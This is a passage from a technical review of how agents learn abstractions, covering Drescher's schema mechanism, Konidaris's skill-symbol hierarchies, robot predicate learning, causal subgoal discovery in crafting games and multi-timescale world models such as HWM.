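### A simulated infant and its invented objects

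*Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (Drescher, 1980) proposed a program based on Jean Piaget's theory of how infants learn through movement and sensation. Drescher called the program the schema mechanism and described a working version in his doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), and in a 1991 book of the same name. *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) explains the program in detail and reports an attempt to rebuild it.

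The program controls a simulated robot with one hand and a movable gaze, in a world of 7 by 7 squares. It has ten actions, such as moving the hand by one square, shifting the gaze or closing the hand. About 140 binary signals indicate things like the hand's position and whether an object touches the fingers. At first, the program has no information about how the signals and actions are related.

The agent stores what it learns as rules called schemas, which consist of a context, an action and a result. One schema has the context "an object touches the fingers", the action "close the hand" and the result "the hand is holding something". A schema only predicts what the action would do in that context, and isn't an instruction to take it.

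The program builds this rule in two steps. It first finds that the "holding" signal turns on more often when the hand closes than when the robot does something else. The resulting rule, "closing the hand leads to holding something", is unreliable because there is often nothing to hold. The program then looks for signals that make the rule succeed more often if they are on beforehand, and finds the one for touch at the fingers. Adding one signal at a time avoids searching every combination. A context can require each of the 140 signals to be on or off, or ignore it, so there are more than 10⁶⁶ possible contexts. Ramstad's version chooses its actions at random, so its comparisons are experiments and not just correlations.

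Some rules stay unreliable whatever signals the program adds. One object in the simulated world moves between four positions, about once every 200 time steps. A rule that predicts the program will see the object after shifting its gaze to one of these positions is therefore right only about a quarter of the time. But if the rule has just succeeded, it will probably succeed again, because the object tends to stay where it is.

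When the program finds a rule that is unreliable overall but consistent over short periods, it creates a new variable, called a synthetic item, for the unseen condition that makes the rule work. The item is on when the rule would succeed if the robot took the action. The program switches it on after a success and off after a failure, and marks it as unknown once the condition has lasted about as long as it usually does. In this case, the item means "the object is at that position". It can stay on while the robot looks elsewhere and none of the original signals indicates the object. Like Crutchfield's causal states, it depends on past experience, but its meaning comes from what the robot could do.

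In Drescher's own experiment, the program learned to grasp objects, to touch what it saw and to look at what it touched. It also learned 55 of the 80 rules for how an object's image moves across the visual field when the gaze shifts. It created items for places where the robot would feel an object and items for places where it would see one, then connected them. For example, it learned that if there was something to feel at a certain place, looking there would bring an object into view. Ramstad writes that the program seemed to gain "some idea of the concept of objects".

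The evidence is stronger for the simple rules than for the objects. Drescher used a parallel computer with over 4,000 processors and reported a single run in each publication. Ramstad ran a new version 20 times on a workstation, with room for about half as many rules as in the 1991 book. The new version learned an average of 41 of the 80 gaze rules, and all but one of the other categories of simple rule appeared in at least some runs. But it couldn't perform the multi-step actions that Drescher's program used to build its object-like items, so Ramstad couldn't check that result. Holmes and Isbell (2004), in *Schema Learning*, later extended the mechanism to signals with more than two values and improved how it tracks hidden conditions, which made its predictions much more accurate.

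### Treating a long behaviour as one step

Reinforcement learning researchers now usually describe multi-step behaviours as options, each with a policy, a stopping rule and a set of states where it can start. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of "open the door", which can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its stopping rule ends the option when the door is open. A single elementary action is also an option, which always stops after one step.

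To plan with an option, an agent needs a model of it, which gives the probability of each end state and duration, and the reward collected on the way. Suppose a robot opens a door in 10 seconds with probability 0.8 and in 20 seconds with probability 0.2, and each second costs 1. The model predicts an open door at an average cost of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, so the planner doesn't have to simulate the hand's movements. In general, the value of choosing option o in state s is

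the sum over s′ and τ of P(s′, τ | s, o) × [R(s′, τ | s, o) + γ^τ × V(s′)]

Here τ is the number of steps the option takes, R is the reward collected during those steps, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of the state where the option ends. This is the usual calculation for a single action, except that the discount depends on how long the option runs.

Options make plans shorter, but the states s and s′ in this formula are as detailed as before. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, points out that an agent with options still has to plan in its original state space. A robot that can open a door in one step must still predict each of its joint angles and the position of every object in the room afterwards, even if all that matters is whether it can walk through.

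### The symbols that planning requires

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, showed that an agent's options also determine which states it needs to tell apart. Their *From Skills to Symbols* (2018) extends this work and begins with a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The robot may be on a small grid, on a large grid or in a real room, where it has cameras and motors. These problems differ enormously in size, but if the robot can already approach the key, approach the lock, pick up the key and open the lock, it can plan in all three worlds with the same four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open.

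A symbol, in their sense, is a name for a set of detailed states, together with a test the agent can run to check whether its current state is in the set. To find out which sets a planner needs, they ask when an agent can be certain of carrying out a plan.

Suppose the agent may start anywhere in a set Z, and plans to use option 1 and then option 2. It can be sure of starting option 1 only if the whole of Z lies inside that option's start set, I₁. Let Z₁ be the set of states where option 1 might leave the agent, which Konidaris and colleagues call its image. The agent can be sure of starting option 2 only if the whole of Z₁ lies inside I₂. With ⊆ for "is contained in", the plan is feasible exactly when

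Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

Each further option adds another condition of this kind. The goal counts as a last option that can start only in the goal states.

Symbols for the start sets, plus a way to compute the images, are therefore sufficient to check any plan. They are also necessary, because the conditions hold exactly when the plan is feasible, so any correct test must give the same answers. For example, if a planner didn't distinguish a state where the robot can pick up the key from one where it can't, it would misjudge the one-step plan "pick up the key" in one of them.

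Images can be hard to compute. If an option sends every state to its own arbitrary successor, the shortest description of its results is the full list. Konidaris and colleagues therefore focus on subgoal options, which end in the same set of states wherever they start. Each needs only two symbols, one for where it can start and one for where it ends, so n options need 2n symbols.

A robot that moves around a house might have three such options, and so six symbols:

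| Option | Where it can start | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the hall | anywhere | somewhere in the hall |
| Go to the doorway | anywhere in the hall | in the doorway |
| Dock | anywhere with a view of the charger | on the charger |

Suppose the robot can see the charger from the doorway but from only half of the hall. "Go to the hall, then dock" is not feasible, because the robot may stop in the half where it can't see the charger. "Go to the hall, go to the doorway, then dock" is feasible from anywhere. The robot can store such facts in a plan graph, which has one node for each option and an arrow from one option to another if the first always ends where the second can start. Building the graph takes about n² comparisons for n options. The planner can then discard the detailed states and search the graph for paths.

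Skills that don't fit this pattern can often be split into skills that do. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms from different places, but the agent can treat it as a separate skill for each door. Other skills change only part of the world. A robot that picks up a cup leaves the furniture where it was, so its planner also needs symbols for what stays the same. Konidaris and colleagues show how to build these symbols too, in a form that standard planning programs accept. One such program solved a planning problem in a simulated playroom with 33 continuous variables in a few milliseconds.

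The original test handles only certainties, but *From Skills to Symbols* also replaces the sets of states with probability distributions, so a planner can estimate a plan's chance of success and expected reward. The researchers tested this version on a real robot that had to take a bottle out of a cupboard. From depth images, map positions and joint angles, the robot learned a symbol that is on when the cupboard door is open, because the robot can pick up the bottle only then.

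### Alternating between skills and symbols

Konidaris's skill-symbol loop repeats this construction to build a hierarchy. The agent starts with a detailed decision process and acquires some options. It then works out the symbols it needs to plan with them, which gives a new decision process with fewer states. In this new process, the agent combines its existing options into longer ones, works out their symbols, and so on. Every state at one level stands for a set of states at the level below, and the agent can turn any high-level plan into low-level actions without revising the plan. The choice of options fully determines the symbols.

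Konidaris illustrates the loop with a robot that sometimes has to move an apple from one box to another. This is a thought experiment, not a test on a real robot. The robot begins with five motor skills:

- move the gripper above box 1;
- move the gripper above box 2;
- close the fingers loosely around the apple ("pregrasp");
- grip it firmly ("grasp");
- release it.

The first set of symbols leaves out the robot's joints and motors but includes details such as whether the fingers are around the apple. The robot then finds that "grasp" always follows "pregrasp", so it replaces the two with a single skill, "grab apple". This leaves four skills, and the robot no longer needs to represent the state in which its fingers are around the apple but not yet gripping it. In the next round, it combines the remaining skills into one, "swap apple", which moves the apple from whichever box it is in to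 the other. The only facts left are "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2".

### From 650 states to four

Konidaris tested the approach on Taxi, a standard problem in hierarchical reinforcement learning. A taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls and four depots (red, green, blue and yellow). It can move one square at a time, pick up a passenger on its own square and drop the passenger off.

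If the passenger is outside the taxi, the taxi and the passenger can each be on any of 25 squares, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 states. If the passenger is inside, they share a square, which adds 25 states, for a total of 650.

The agent expects most jobs to run from one depot to another, so its first options are to drive to each of the four depots. It also keeps "pick up" and "put down". "Drive to blue" always puts the taxi at the blue depot, but the passenger moves only if they are in the taxi, so the method splits this option in two, one for each case. The new level needs only the states where the taxi and passenger are at depots. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 states with the passenger outside the taxi and 4 with the passenger inside, for a total of 20.

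At the next level, each option picks up the passenger, wherever they are, and takes them to a particular depot. The option works from any taxi position and always leaves the taxi at the destination. The state therefore no longer needs to include the taxi's position, and only four states remain, one for each depot where the passenger can be.

| Level | What the agent chooses between | States |
|---|---|---|
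| 0 | moving one square, picking up, putting down | 650 |
| 1 | driving to a depot, picking up, putting down | 20 |
| 2 | taking the passenger to a depot | 4 |

To handle a request, the planner begins at the top and moves down until it finds a level where it can express the request and solve it. The states it starts from at that level must cover every possible starting situation, and the states it aims for must contain only situations that satisfy the request. Konidaris timed three requests:

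1. Take the passenger from the blue depot to the red one, with the taxi starting at an unknown depot. Level 2 is enough.
2. Start in the same situation, but finish with the taxi at the yellow depot. Level 2 has no information about the taxi's position, so the planner uses level 1.
3. Take the passenger from blue to square (1,4), which is not a depot. Neither upper level has a state for this, so the planner has to return to the original 650 states.

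The times, in milliseconds, were:

| Request | Hierarchy | Options without new states | Single moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 | 770 | 1,423 |
| 2 | 11 | 1,011 | 1,767 |
| 3 | 1,343 | 1,174 | 1,315 |

For the first two requests, options alone cut planning time by less than half, while options with matching symbols cut it by more than 99%. For the third, the hierarchy was slower than both alternatives. Ruling out the two upper levels took 12 of the 1,343 milliseconds. Most of the gap between the hierarchy and options alone probably arises because the hierarchy's bottom level contains only single moves, whereas the planner with options alone can still drive to a depot in one step.

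If all requests were like either the first or the third, the hierarchy would still save time on average as long as no more than about 82% were like the third, not counting the time needed to build it. But each extra level adds some matching time to every request it can't handle. A level can waste much more time if it has states that match a request but no route between them, because the planner then does a full search before failing. Konidaris concludes that deeper hierarchies aren't always better, and that a level is worth adding only if it is much smaller than the one below and solves many of the likely tasks.

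### Where the skills come from

Konidaris designed the Taxi options by hand, so the example shows how to find states given good skills, but not how to find the skills. In a later review, *On the necessity of abstraction* (2019), he concedes that when skills determine the symbols, "everything hinges" on discovering the skills, which is a very hard problem. Poorly chosen options can even slow learning. Many methods look for useful subgoals, such as doorways that lie on many shortest paths, and others take them from a learned causal graph. Finding the best options is computationally intractable in general, even in a very simple version of the problem.

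Konidaris warns that if an agent groups states first and then learns skills for moving between the groups, it may form groups that no feasible skill connects. Starting from skills avoids this problem because every symbol describes states in which some skill can start or end.

The drawback is that the symbols change with the agent's skills. If the taxi also had an option for driving to square (1,4), level 1 would have 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 states instead of 20 for the same grid, and the planner could handle the third request at that level. A robot without a gripper would have no use for a symbol meaning "holding the key", even in the same room as a robot that needs one. In terms of faithful abstraction, each level covers only the interventions that its options can carry out. This is reasonable for planning, but people also have concepts of things they can't control, such as earthquakes, which they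 can neither start nor stop.

### Robots that learn predicates

Researchers have recently tried to reduce how much they must supply by hand. Much of this work concerns predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about objects, such as "the jug is under the tap". A predicate is more reusable than a symbol for one situation because it applies to any jug and any tap.

*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) recovers the predicates of a planning problem without observing its states. The learner sees only sequences of actions, such as "pick up block A, put down block A". If the same block is never picked up twice in a row, for instance, the learner can infer that picking it up changes a hidden fact and putting it down changes it back. The method works for any number of hidden predicates, but it is not a robot system, and it needs records that already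 name the actions and objects.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) works with robot skills whose inner workings the learner can't see. It uses pretrained AI models to invent predicates that describe when the skills work and what they change, then passes the results to an ordinary planner. It has to be given the skills, but not predicates, descriptions of the skills' effects or practice tasks. It works both in simulation and on real robots.

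All these symbols describe changes that the agent makes, but some processes continue without it. For example, water in a kettle keeps heating after a robot switches the kettle on and walks away. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot separate models of such processes. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, a strength and a range of possible delays. A planner can then have the robot chop vegetables while the water boils, and skip the moments when none of its predicates change.

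The robot starts with one or two demonstrations and improves its model by trying to solve practice tasks. A large language model proposes predicates, which are short programs that inspect the scene, and proposes possible conditions for each process. The learner keeps the proposals that best explain the robot's experience without making the model too complicated. The language model's suggestions matter because a single process can have as many as 2⁵⁰ candidate sets of conditions, far too many to test.

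Liang and colleagues tested this on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated settings, with more objects and harder goals than in training. The robot solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or blowing a ball through a maze with fans, and over 80% of those that involved growing plants or boiling water. It needed at most three rounds of practice, while a hierarchical reinforcement learner with about 1,000 times more interactions did poorly. Timing was essential, since the robot solved almost nothing when it used a hand-written model that gave every process the same delay.

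In one of the failures, the robot learned only part of what causes a spill. Water spills if the tap runs with no jug underneath, and also if the jug underneath is full, but the robot learned only the first rule. If somebody puts a full jug under a running tap, the detailed simulation produces a spill and the coarse model doesn't. The learned model is therefore not causally consistent in Rubenstein's sense in this case, although Liang and colleagues describe it that way.

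*ExoPredicator* removes the restriction to the agent's own effects and the need for people to design most of the predicates. People still have to design a few basic predicates and the motor skills, such as picking, placing and pouring. The language model also supplies ready-made concepts, since it has learned from text by people who already distinguish jugs, taps and spills. It still proposed the predicates even when Liang and colleagues removed it from the search for conditions. The experiments therefore show that a robot can use experience to choose among predicates and test them, but they are weaker evidence that experience alone produces predicates. The robot that learned to tell when the cupboard was open is better evidence for that, although its skills were also ready-made.

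Other systems learn the skills too. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns symbols from raw demonstrations, uses them to break tasks into subtasks and trains a separate skill for each one. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) cuts demonstrations into skills and writes each demonstration as a string with one letter per skill. A text-compression program then finds recurring sequences and combines each into a longer skill, which automates the step from "pregrasp" and "grasp" to "grab apple". However, a sequence may recur only because of the demonstrators' habits, so the learner still has to check what the new skill achieves and when it works.

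*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) compares several ways for a robot to represent its skills, including one that it extracts from demonstrations without any skill labels. In another, a network compares the scene before and after a demonstration and compresses the change into a code, from which a second network predicts the later scene. Skills with the same code count as the same kind of action, so they are grouped by what they change rather than by how the arm moves. This assumes that each skill ends with the objects at rest in known positions. The researchers still use a hand-written list of preconditions and effects to tell which skill the robot has performed.

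## Subgoal hierarchies learned from causal graphs

An agent can find out what a skill achieves by using it and watching what changes. In a mining game, a player who has learned to make a stone pickaxe may discover that it can dig out iron ore. Mining iron is then a new skill to practise, and having iron may lead to further discoveries. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that learns this way. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, added a theory of which skill to try next.

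### Achieving a condition as an intervention

An agent in a game can learn a policy that obtains a stone pickaxe, though it can't directly set the variable "has a stone pickaxe" to 1. Khorasani and colleagues call a subgoal controllable if the agent's policy achieves it within an episode with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. If the subgoal then stays achieved, running the policy has the same result as the intervention do(pickaxe = 1) with at least that probability, so each subgoal the agent learns to control allows a new experiment.

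Suppose random play produces a pickaxe in one episode out of 1,000. In 10,000 episodes, the agent would get a pickaxe only 10 times, too few to learn much about what pickaxes do. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would get one 9,000 times. Peng and colleagues found that causal graphs learned from skilled play were much more accurate than graphs learned from random actions.

Interventions also show which way the arrows point. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the causal graph behind images of falling dominoes. The program recovered the true graph when given 1,800 extra records from interventions, but couldn't determine the direction of six of the arrows when given the same number of extra observations instead.

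Achieving a subgoal is not quite an ideal intervention, though, because the policy has to collect wood and stone before it can make the pickaxe. The agent therefore changes the causes of the pickaxe along with the pickaxe itself, and it still cannot answer some causal questions.

### From stone pickaxes to iron ore

Peng and colleagues' program starts with a list of variables, such as the number of stone pickaxes or pieces of iron ore in the agent's backpack. Each variable provides two possible subgoals, to increase it and to decrease it. At first, the agent controls only its own actions, so it begins by experimenting with those. It then repeats a loop:

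1. Use the available skills to change the variables it controls, and record what happens to the others.
2. Estimate which variables cause which. The program tries out many possible graphs, favours those that predict the recorded changes well, and keeps an arrow if its estimated probability exceeds 80%.
3. Pick out new variables whose causes are all under the agent's control, and train policies to raise and lower them.
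4. Add a variable to the controllable set if its policies succeed often enough.

Once the agent can obtain stone pickaxes, it finds that having one affects its chance of getting iron ore. It then trains a policy for getting iron ore that can use "get a stone pickaxe" as a single action, much like an option. The agent can then vary its supply of iron ore and look for the effects. It repeats this process until it finds no new causes, and then a top-level policy learns to combine the skills for the actual task.

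The researchers tested the program in two games. In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of Minecraft on a 10-by-10 grid, the agent has to gather materials and craft tools to obtain a diamond, and gets no reward until it does. In Eden, it has to find food and water and survive the night, and its only feedback is a penalty when it dies. In both games, the program learned faster and ended up performing better than four other hierarchical methods. Three of the four still had a success rate near zero in 2D-Minecraft after a million steps. All the methods used the same kind of subgoals, and one had a list from which the researchers had removed the useless ones, so the advantage came from how the program explored and ordered its subgoals.

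The learned graphs sometimes contained an incorrect arrow directly from sticks to iron ore, leaving out the stone pickaxe between them. Peng and colleagues suggest that skipping steps may speed up training. The shortcut still puts the skills in a workable order, but it wrongly implies that an agent with a stick and no pickaxe can get iron ore.

### Subgoals that need all their causes or any of them

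Khorasani and colleagues distinguish AND subgoals, which require all their parents (the subgoals with arrows pointing to them), from OR subgoals, which require only one. Making a pickaxe that takes both wood and stone is an AND subgoal, while opening a door with either a key or a crowbar is an OR subgoal.

Their small example is a craftsman on a grid who can move in four directions, pick things up and craft. He gets a reward only for making a pickaxe. He knows that wood, stone and pickaxes exist, but not how they are related. He learns as follows:

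1. He practises getting each item and learns to collect wood and stone. Both are now controllable, but he can't yet make a pickaxe.
2. He chooses stone for his first experiment. In many episodes, he collects stone and then acts at random for a while. Pickaxes almost never appear, because he usually has no wood.
3. He adds wood to the experiment. Pickaxes now appear in some of the episodes in which he has both materials, so he draws arrows from wood and stone to the pickaxe.
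4. He trains a policy for making a pickaxe that collects the materials first.

The method also gives each subgoal a level. A subgoal without parents has level 0, and any other subgoal is one level above its highest parent:

level(g) = 1 + the highest level among the parents of g

Wood and stone are at level 0, so the pickaxe is at level 1. A tool that required a pickaxe and wood would be at level 2.

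The method finds the arrows by predicting whether a subgoal will be achieved at the next step. It takes a weighted sum of the current subgoals, each counted as 1 if achieved and 0 if not, and predicts success when the sum is above zero. With the rule "wood + stone − 1.5", the sum is positive only if the craftsman has both materials. With "wood + stone − 0.5", either is enough, so the same formula can represent both kinds of subgoal. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights discourages unnecessary arrows. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model with random errors, the positive weights in the best solution identify the true parents.

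### Choosing the next experiment

An agent may control dozens of subgoals that have nothing to do with its final goal. To avoid wasting time on them, Khorasani and colleagues estimate how much achieving a set of subgoals A would raise the chance of reaching the final goal, while the agent holds another set B unachieved:

effect of A = E[Xₙ | do(A = 1), do(B = 0)] − E[Xₙ | do(A = 0), do(B = 0)]

Here Xₙ is 1 if the final goal has been reached after a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise, and E is its average. The agent estimates both averages by running its learned causal model for 20 steps.

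Suppose a craftsman with both wood and stone makes a pickaxe within 20 steps 30% of the time, but never makes one if either is missing. Without wood, the effect of stone is 0 − 0 = 0, and without stone, the effect of wood is also 0. But the effect of having both is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

The simplest rule chooses the single controllable subgoal with the largest effect, with B empty. Under some further conditions, this rule requires the least training when every subgoal is an AND subgoal, because the agent then needs everything upstream of the goal. A second rule chooses the path to the goal that requires the least training, counting the skills the agent would have to train on the way. It is best when every subgoal is an OR subgoal, since one path is then enough. A third rule combines the two by scoring whole sets of subgoals while holding the other controllable ones at 0, so it can account for the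 joint effect of wood and stone. However, the number of sets doubles with each additional controllable subgoal.

Khorasani and colleagues compare the cost of a targeted choice with that of a random one for n subgoals:

| Causal graph | Targeted choice, at most about | Random choice, at least about |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in which each subgoal leads to b others | b · log²n | b · n² |
| Sparse random graph | n^(4/3 + 2c/3) · log n | n² |

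These are growth rates, not exact values. In the random graph, each possible arrow exists with probability c · log n/(n − 1), where c is between 0 and 1. As c approaches 1, the exponent for the targeted choice approaches 2, so the proven advantage disappears.

A tree of 121 subgoals shows why a targeted agent needs less work than one that chooses at random. The tree has one subgoal at the top, each subgoal leads to three others, and the final goal is one of the 81 at the bottom. In the researchers' simplified accounting, a round of experiments takes k + 2 units of work if k subgoals are already in the experiment, because the agent has to achieve those again in every episode. A targeted agent needs only the five subgoals on the path to the goal, which take 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 units. An agent that chooses at random will, on average, try 40 of the other bottom subgoals first and use over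 1,000 units in total.

The proof assumes that the agent identifies causes without error and never estimates a zero effect for a subgoal that leads to the final goal. The second assumption is hard to meet early in learning. An agent that has discovered only the top of the tree has no data on the links near the bottom, so it has little basis for telling which branch contains the goal.

### How much targeting helped

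In simulations with artificial graphs, the targeted rules cost less than random choice, especially when there were few arrows. The researchers then compared the methods in 2D-Minecraft by the time they took to reach a 50% success rate:

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Khorasani and colleagues, targeted choice | 33.7 |
| Khorasani and colleagues, random choice | 38.1 |
| Hierarchical method with a hand-cleaned list of subgoals | 133.8 |
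| Peng and colleagues | 352.3 |

The new method was about ten times faster than Peng and colleagues' program, but targeting contributed very little to the speedup. The version that chose subgoals at random was already nine times faster, and targeting reduced its time by only 12%. Ding and colleagues also found that choosing interventions strategically saved no data compared with intervening on each variable in turn.

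The improvement more likely came from better causal discovery. Khorasani and colleagues' learned graphs differed from the true graph by an average of 12.3 arrows, compared with 19.8 for the discovery method Peng and colleagues had used. The new method missed slightly more true arrows (6.0 against 4.2) but added far fewer false ones (6.3 against 15.6). False arrows make the agent achieve unnecessary subgoals before it can practise a new one.

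In CraftWorld, another crafting game, the new method reached a success rate of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for a skill-discovery method called SkiLD. This comparison is weaker because Khorasani and colleagues couldn't reproduce SkiLD's result with the published code, so they used the figure from the SkiLD paper.

### When achievements don't last

Khorasani and colleagues assume that a subgoal, once achieved, stays achieved for the rest of the episode. This is reasonable for skills and durable tools, but wrong for wood that the agent uses up in crafting, or for a full stomach in Eden. It also fails for many moving objects. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to play air hockey, in which the paddle affects the puck only on contact. Once the puck has left the paddle, it may drift away from the target,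 and the robot often can't correct it.

If achievements expire, the order in which an agent pursues them can matter even when the causal graph is correct. Suppose that exploring a cave requires being at the cave with a burning torch. The torch burns for 20 steps, and the walk takes 30. An agent that lights the torch first will arrive after it has burned out, so it needs to walk first. Both subgoals are at level 0, so their levels don't show which should come first, and the agent has to learn the order separately as part of its policy.

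When the assumption does hold, the method can miss causes. Suppose an agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and needs both the pickaxe and the ore to build a machine. If pickaxes last forever, the data contain no case of an agent with ore but no pickaxe, so the method can't discover that the machine requires a pickaxe. Khorasani and colleagues prove that their method can identify the graph except for undiscoverable direct causes like this one.

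The missing arrow does no harm as long as mining is the only source of ore. But if a trader gave the agent ore, the learned graph would wrongly imply that the agent could build the machine without a pickaxe. An ideal intervention that supplied ore alone would have revealed the mistake. A pickaxe that sometimes broke would have revealed it too, but would also make planning harder.

Peng and colleagues' program doesn't need achievements to be permanent. Each of its subgoals is a change in a variable, and after each intervention it collects data only until that variable changes again.

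### Who supplies the variables

Both methods put concepts in order, but people have to supply those concepts as variables. For 2D-Minecraft, Peng and colleagues provided 21 variables besides the agent's action, including "stone pickaxe", "furnace" and "necklace". Khorasani and colleagues also told the agent which variables are resources and which values count as success. The agent can learn that stone pickaxes help it get iron ore, but it doesn't have to work out that certain patterns on the screen are all stone pickaxes.

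The levels also differ from those in a hierarchy of abstraction. A pickaxe is at a higher level than wood because wood is needed to make it, not because "pickaxe" summarizes "wood" and "stone" or is a more abstract concept. The agent does group movements over time, since "get a pickaxe" can stand for a long series of them, but the method does not merge pickaxes, axes and shovels into "tool". Even a perfect graph of this kind would not support the proposal's claim that a learner can keep compressing variables into coarser ones.

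Peng and colleagues reply that finding good variables and using them are separate problems. Many environments already provide observations as lists of distinct quantities, and other researchers have developed ways to extract such quantities from images. The list also doesn't have to be perfect, because the program ignores variables it can't control and still performed competitively when the researchers removed a few useful ones. Khorasani and colleagues similarly suggest that a neural network could turn raw observations into discrete variables for their method to use. Neither group tested a full system that both extracts the variables and uses them.

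More recent work has only partly filled this gap. Ding and colleagues start from images but supply labels that identify each variable and its value. Shen and colleagues assume a state that is already divided into the robot and separate objects.

*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) comes closer to learning the variables themselves. In their example, a lamp has one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing the result of pressing a switch with the result of doing nothing isolates the property the switch controls. Their method trains a network to make such comparisons between images, so that each of its internal variables captures something the agent can change separately.

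The method found useful variables in three simple worlds, including an image version of the Taxi problem. The hardest was DoorKey, where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. The method scored only 0.565 on DoorKey, where 1 means the learned variables match the true ones perfectly. It also failed to isolate the door's vertical position because the agent can't move the door, though the agent has to find the door to open it.

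A pickaxe would present a further difficulty because the "craft" action has a visible effect only when the agent already has wood and stone, which rarely happens in random play. The agent may therefore need skills to discover the pickaxe variable while also needing that variable to learn those skills. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that better control over the environment could help an agent refine its variables, so a learner might alternate between learning skills and refining variables. They don't build a subgoal hierarchy.

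Another option is to learn from recordings that already include skilled behaviour. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a world model trained on 200 tasks, partly from expert play. It divides the model's latent space into four groups, according to whether the agent can control what each group represents and whether that affects the reward. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert, this division raised the average planning score from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 when the researchers changed the background, an object or the layout of a maze. In entirely new environments, the model did no better than random actions. Four groups are also too coarse to serve as subgoals, since a pickaxe would share a group with everything else the agent can control that affects its reward.

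## World models that predict at several timescales

A world model that learns from images has to find its own variables, because it isn't given a list of objects such as pickaxes and furnaces. It turns each image into a vector and learns how the vectors change. Most such models predict one short step at a time, but researchers have recently built some with several levels, in which each higher level predicts over longer steps. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to four levels in *H-JEPA*. Each higher level computes its own vectors from those of the level below. The models learn without named variables or rewards, so they are a fairly direct test of whether a learner can find coarse variables from experience and then find coarser ones from those.

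### Where one timescale fails

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to the right side of a table, and its only instruction is a photograph of the finished scene. A flat planner, which has a single level, uses a world model to predict the results of many sequences of small movements, then picks the sequence whose last predicted vector is closest to the vector for the photograph. This often works for short tasks, but longer ones cause several problems.

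Errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the one before. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, give a bound. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, then after h steps

error ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With ε = 1 and L = 1.2, the error is at most 1 after one step but can reach 87 after 16.

The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. A robot with four possible movements has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 movements.

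Sometimes the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. If the cup is on the left, the arm has to go left first, which makes the scene look less like the photograph. A planner that looks for steady progress may send the empty hand to the right and get stuck there.

Finally, the distance between two vectors can become uninformative. Many training methods push a model's vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. If two unrelated vectors of 192 numbers follow this distribution, the distance between them is about 19.6 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1. The vectors for two distant states may therefore be nearly the same distance apart whether 50 steps or 500 separate the states. Zhao and colleagues found that distances in one flat model levelled off near this value a short way through a simulated pair of rooms. Beyond that point, the planner could hardly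 use them to determine which of two places was nearer to the goal.

### Taking longer steps

Earlier systems had already divided control between timescales. In Director, from 2022, a high-level manager proposes a subgoal in latent space, and a low-level worker has a fixed number of steps to reach it. But as Huang and colleagues point out, Director's world model predicts only one step ahead and learns separately from the hierarchy. Its latent states therefore don't depend on how long the worker has. THICK, from 2024, splits its latent state into quickly and slowly changing parts, and uses changes in the slow parts to mark boundaries between events. Both systems learn from the rewards of particular tasks. Some hierarchical video models, such as Clockwork VAE, give each level its own latent space and update the higher levels less often. Their top levels come to represent slowly changing content,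 but the models learn by reconstructing images and don't plan.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced HWM, which adds a second, slower predictor to an existing world model. During training, the system picks waypoints from recordings. A network compresses all the movements between two waypoints into a short code (a macro-action), and the slower predictor learns where each macro-action leads. To plan, the system searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. Both levels use the same latent space, so the system can pass the first predicted waypoint directly to the low-level planner as a subgoal.

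In a test on recordings of robot arms, the original predictor needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the slower one needed a single step. The original predictor was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the slower one beyond about a second and a half.

On a real arm, HWM put a cup in its place in 70% of 50 trials and a box in 60%. The flat planner used the same low-level model and never succeeded with either. When the researchers gave it one subgoal, a photograph of the arm at the point where it should grasp the object, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The low-level model could therefore predict the necessary movements well enough, and the flat planner had failed because it couldn't find them on its own.

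A larger network doesn't explain the gain either. In the hardest version of Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, a flat model succeeded 17% of the time with 44 million parameters and 15% of the time with 98 million. HWM succeeded 61% of the time with 94 million.

HWM's success rate depends on the length of the long step, though. In difficult mazes, it rose from 50% with steps of 6 time units to 78% with steps of 12, then fell slightly to 75% with steps of 14.

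### Giving each level its own space

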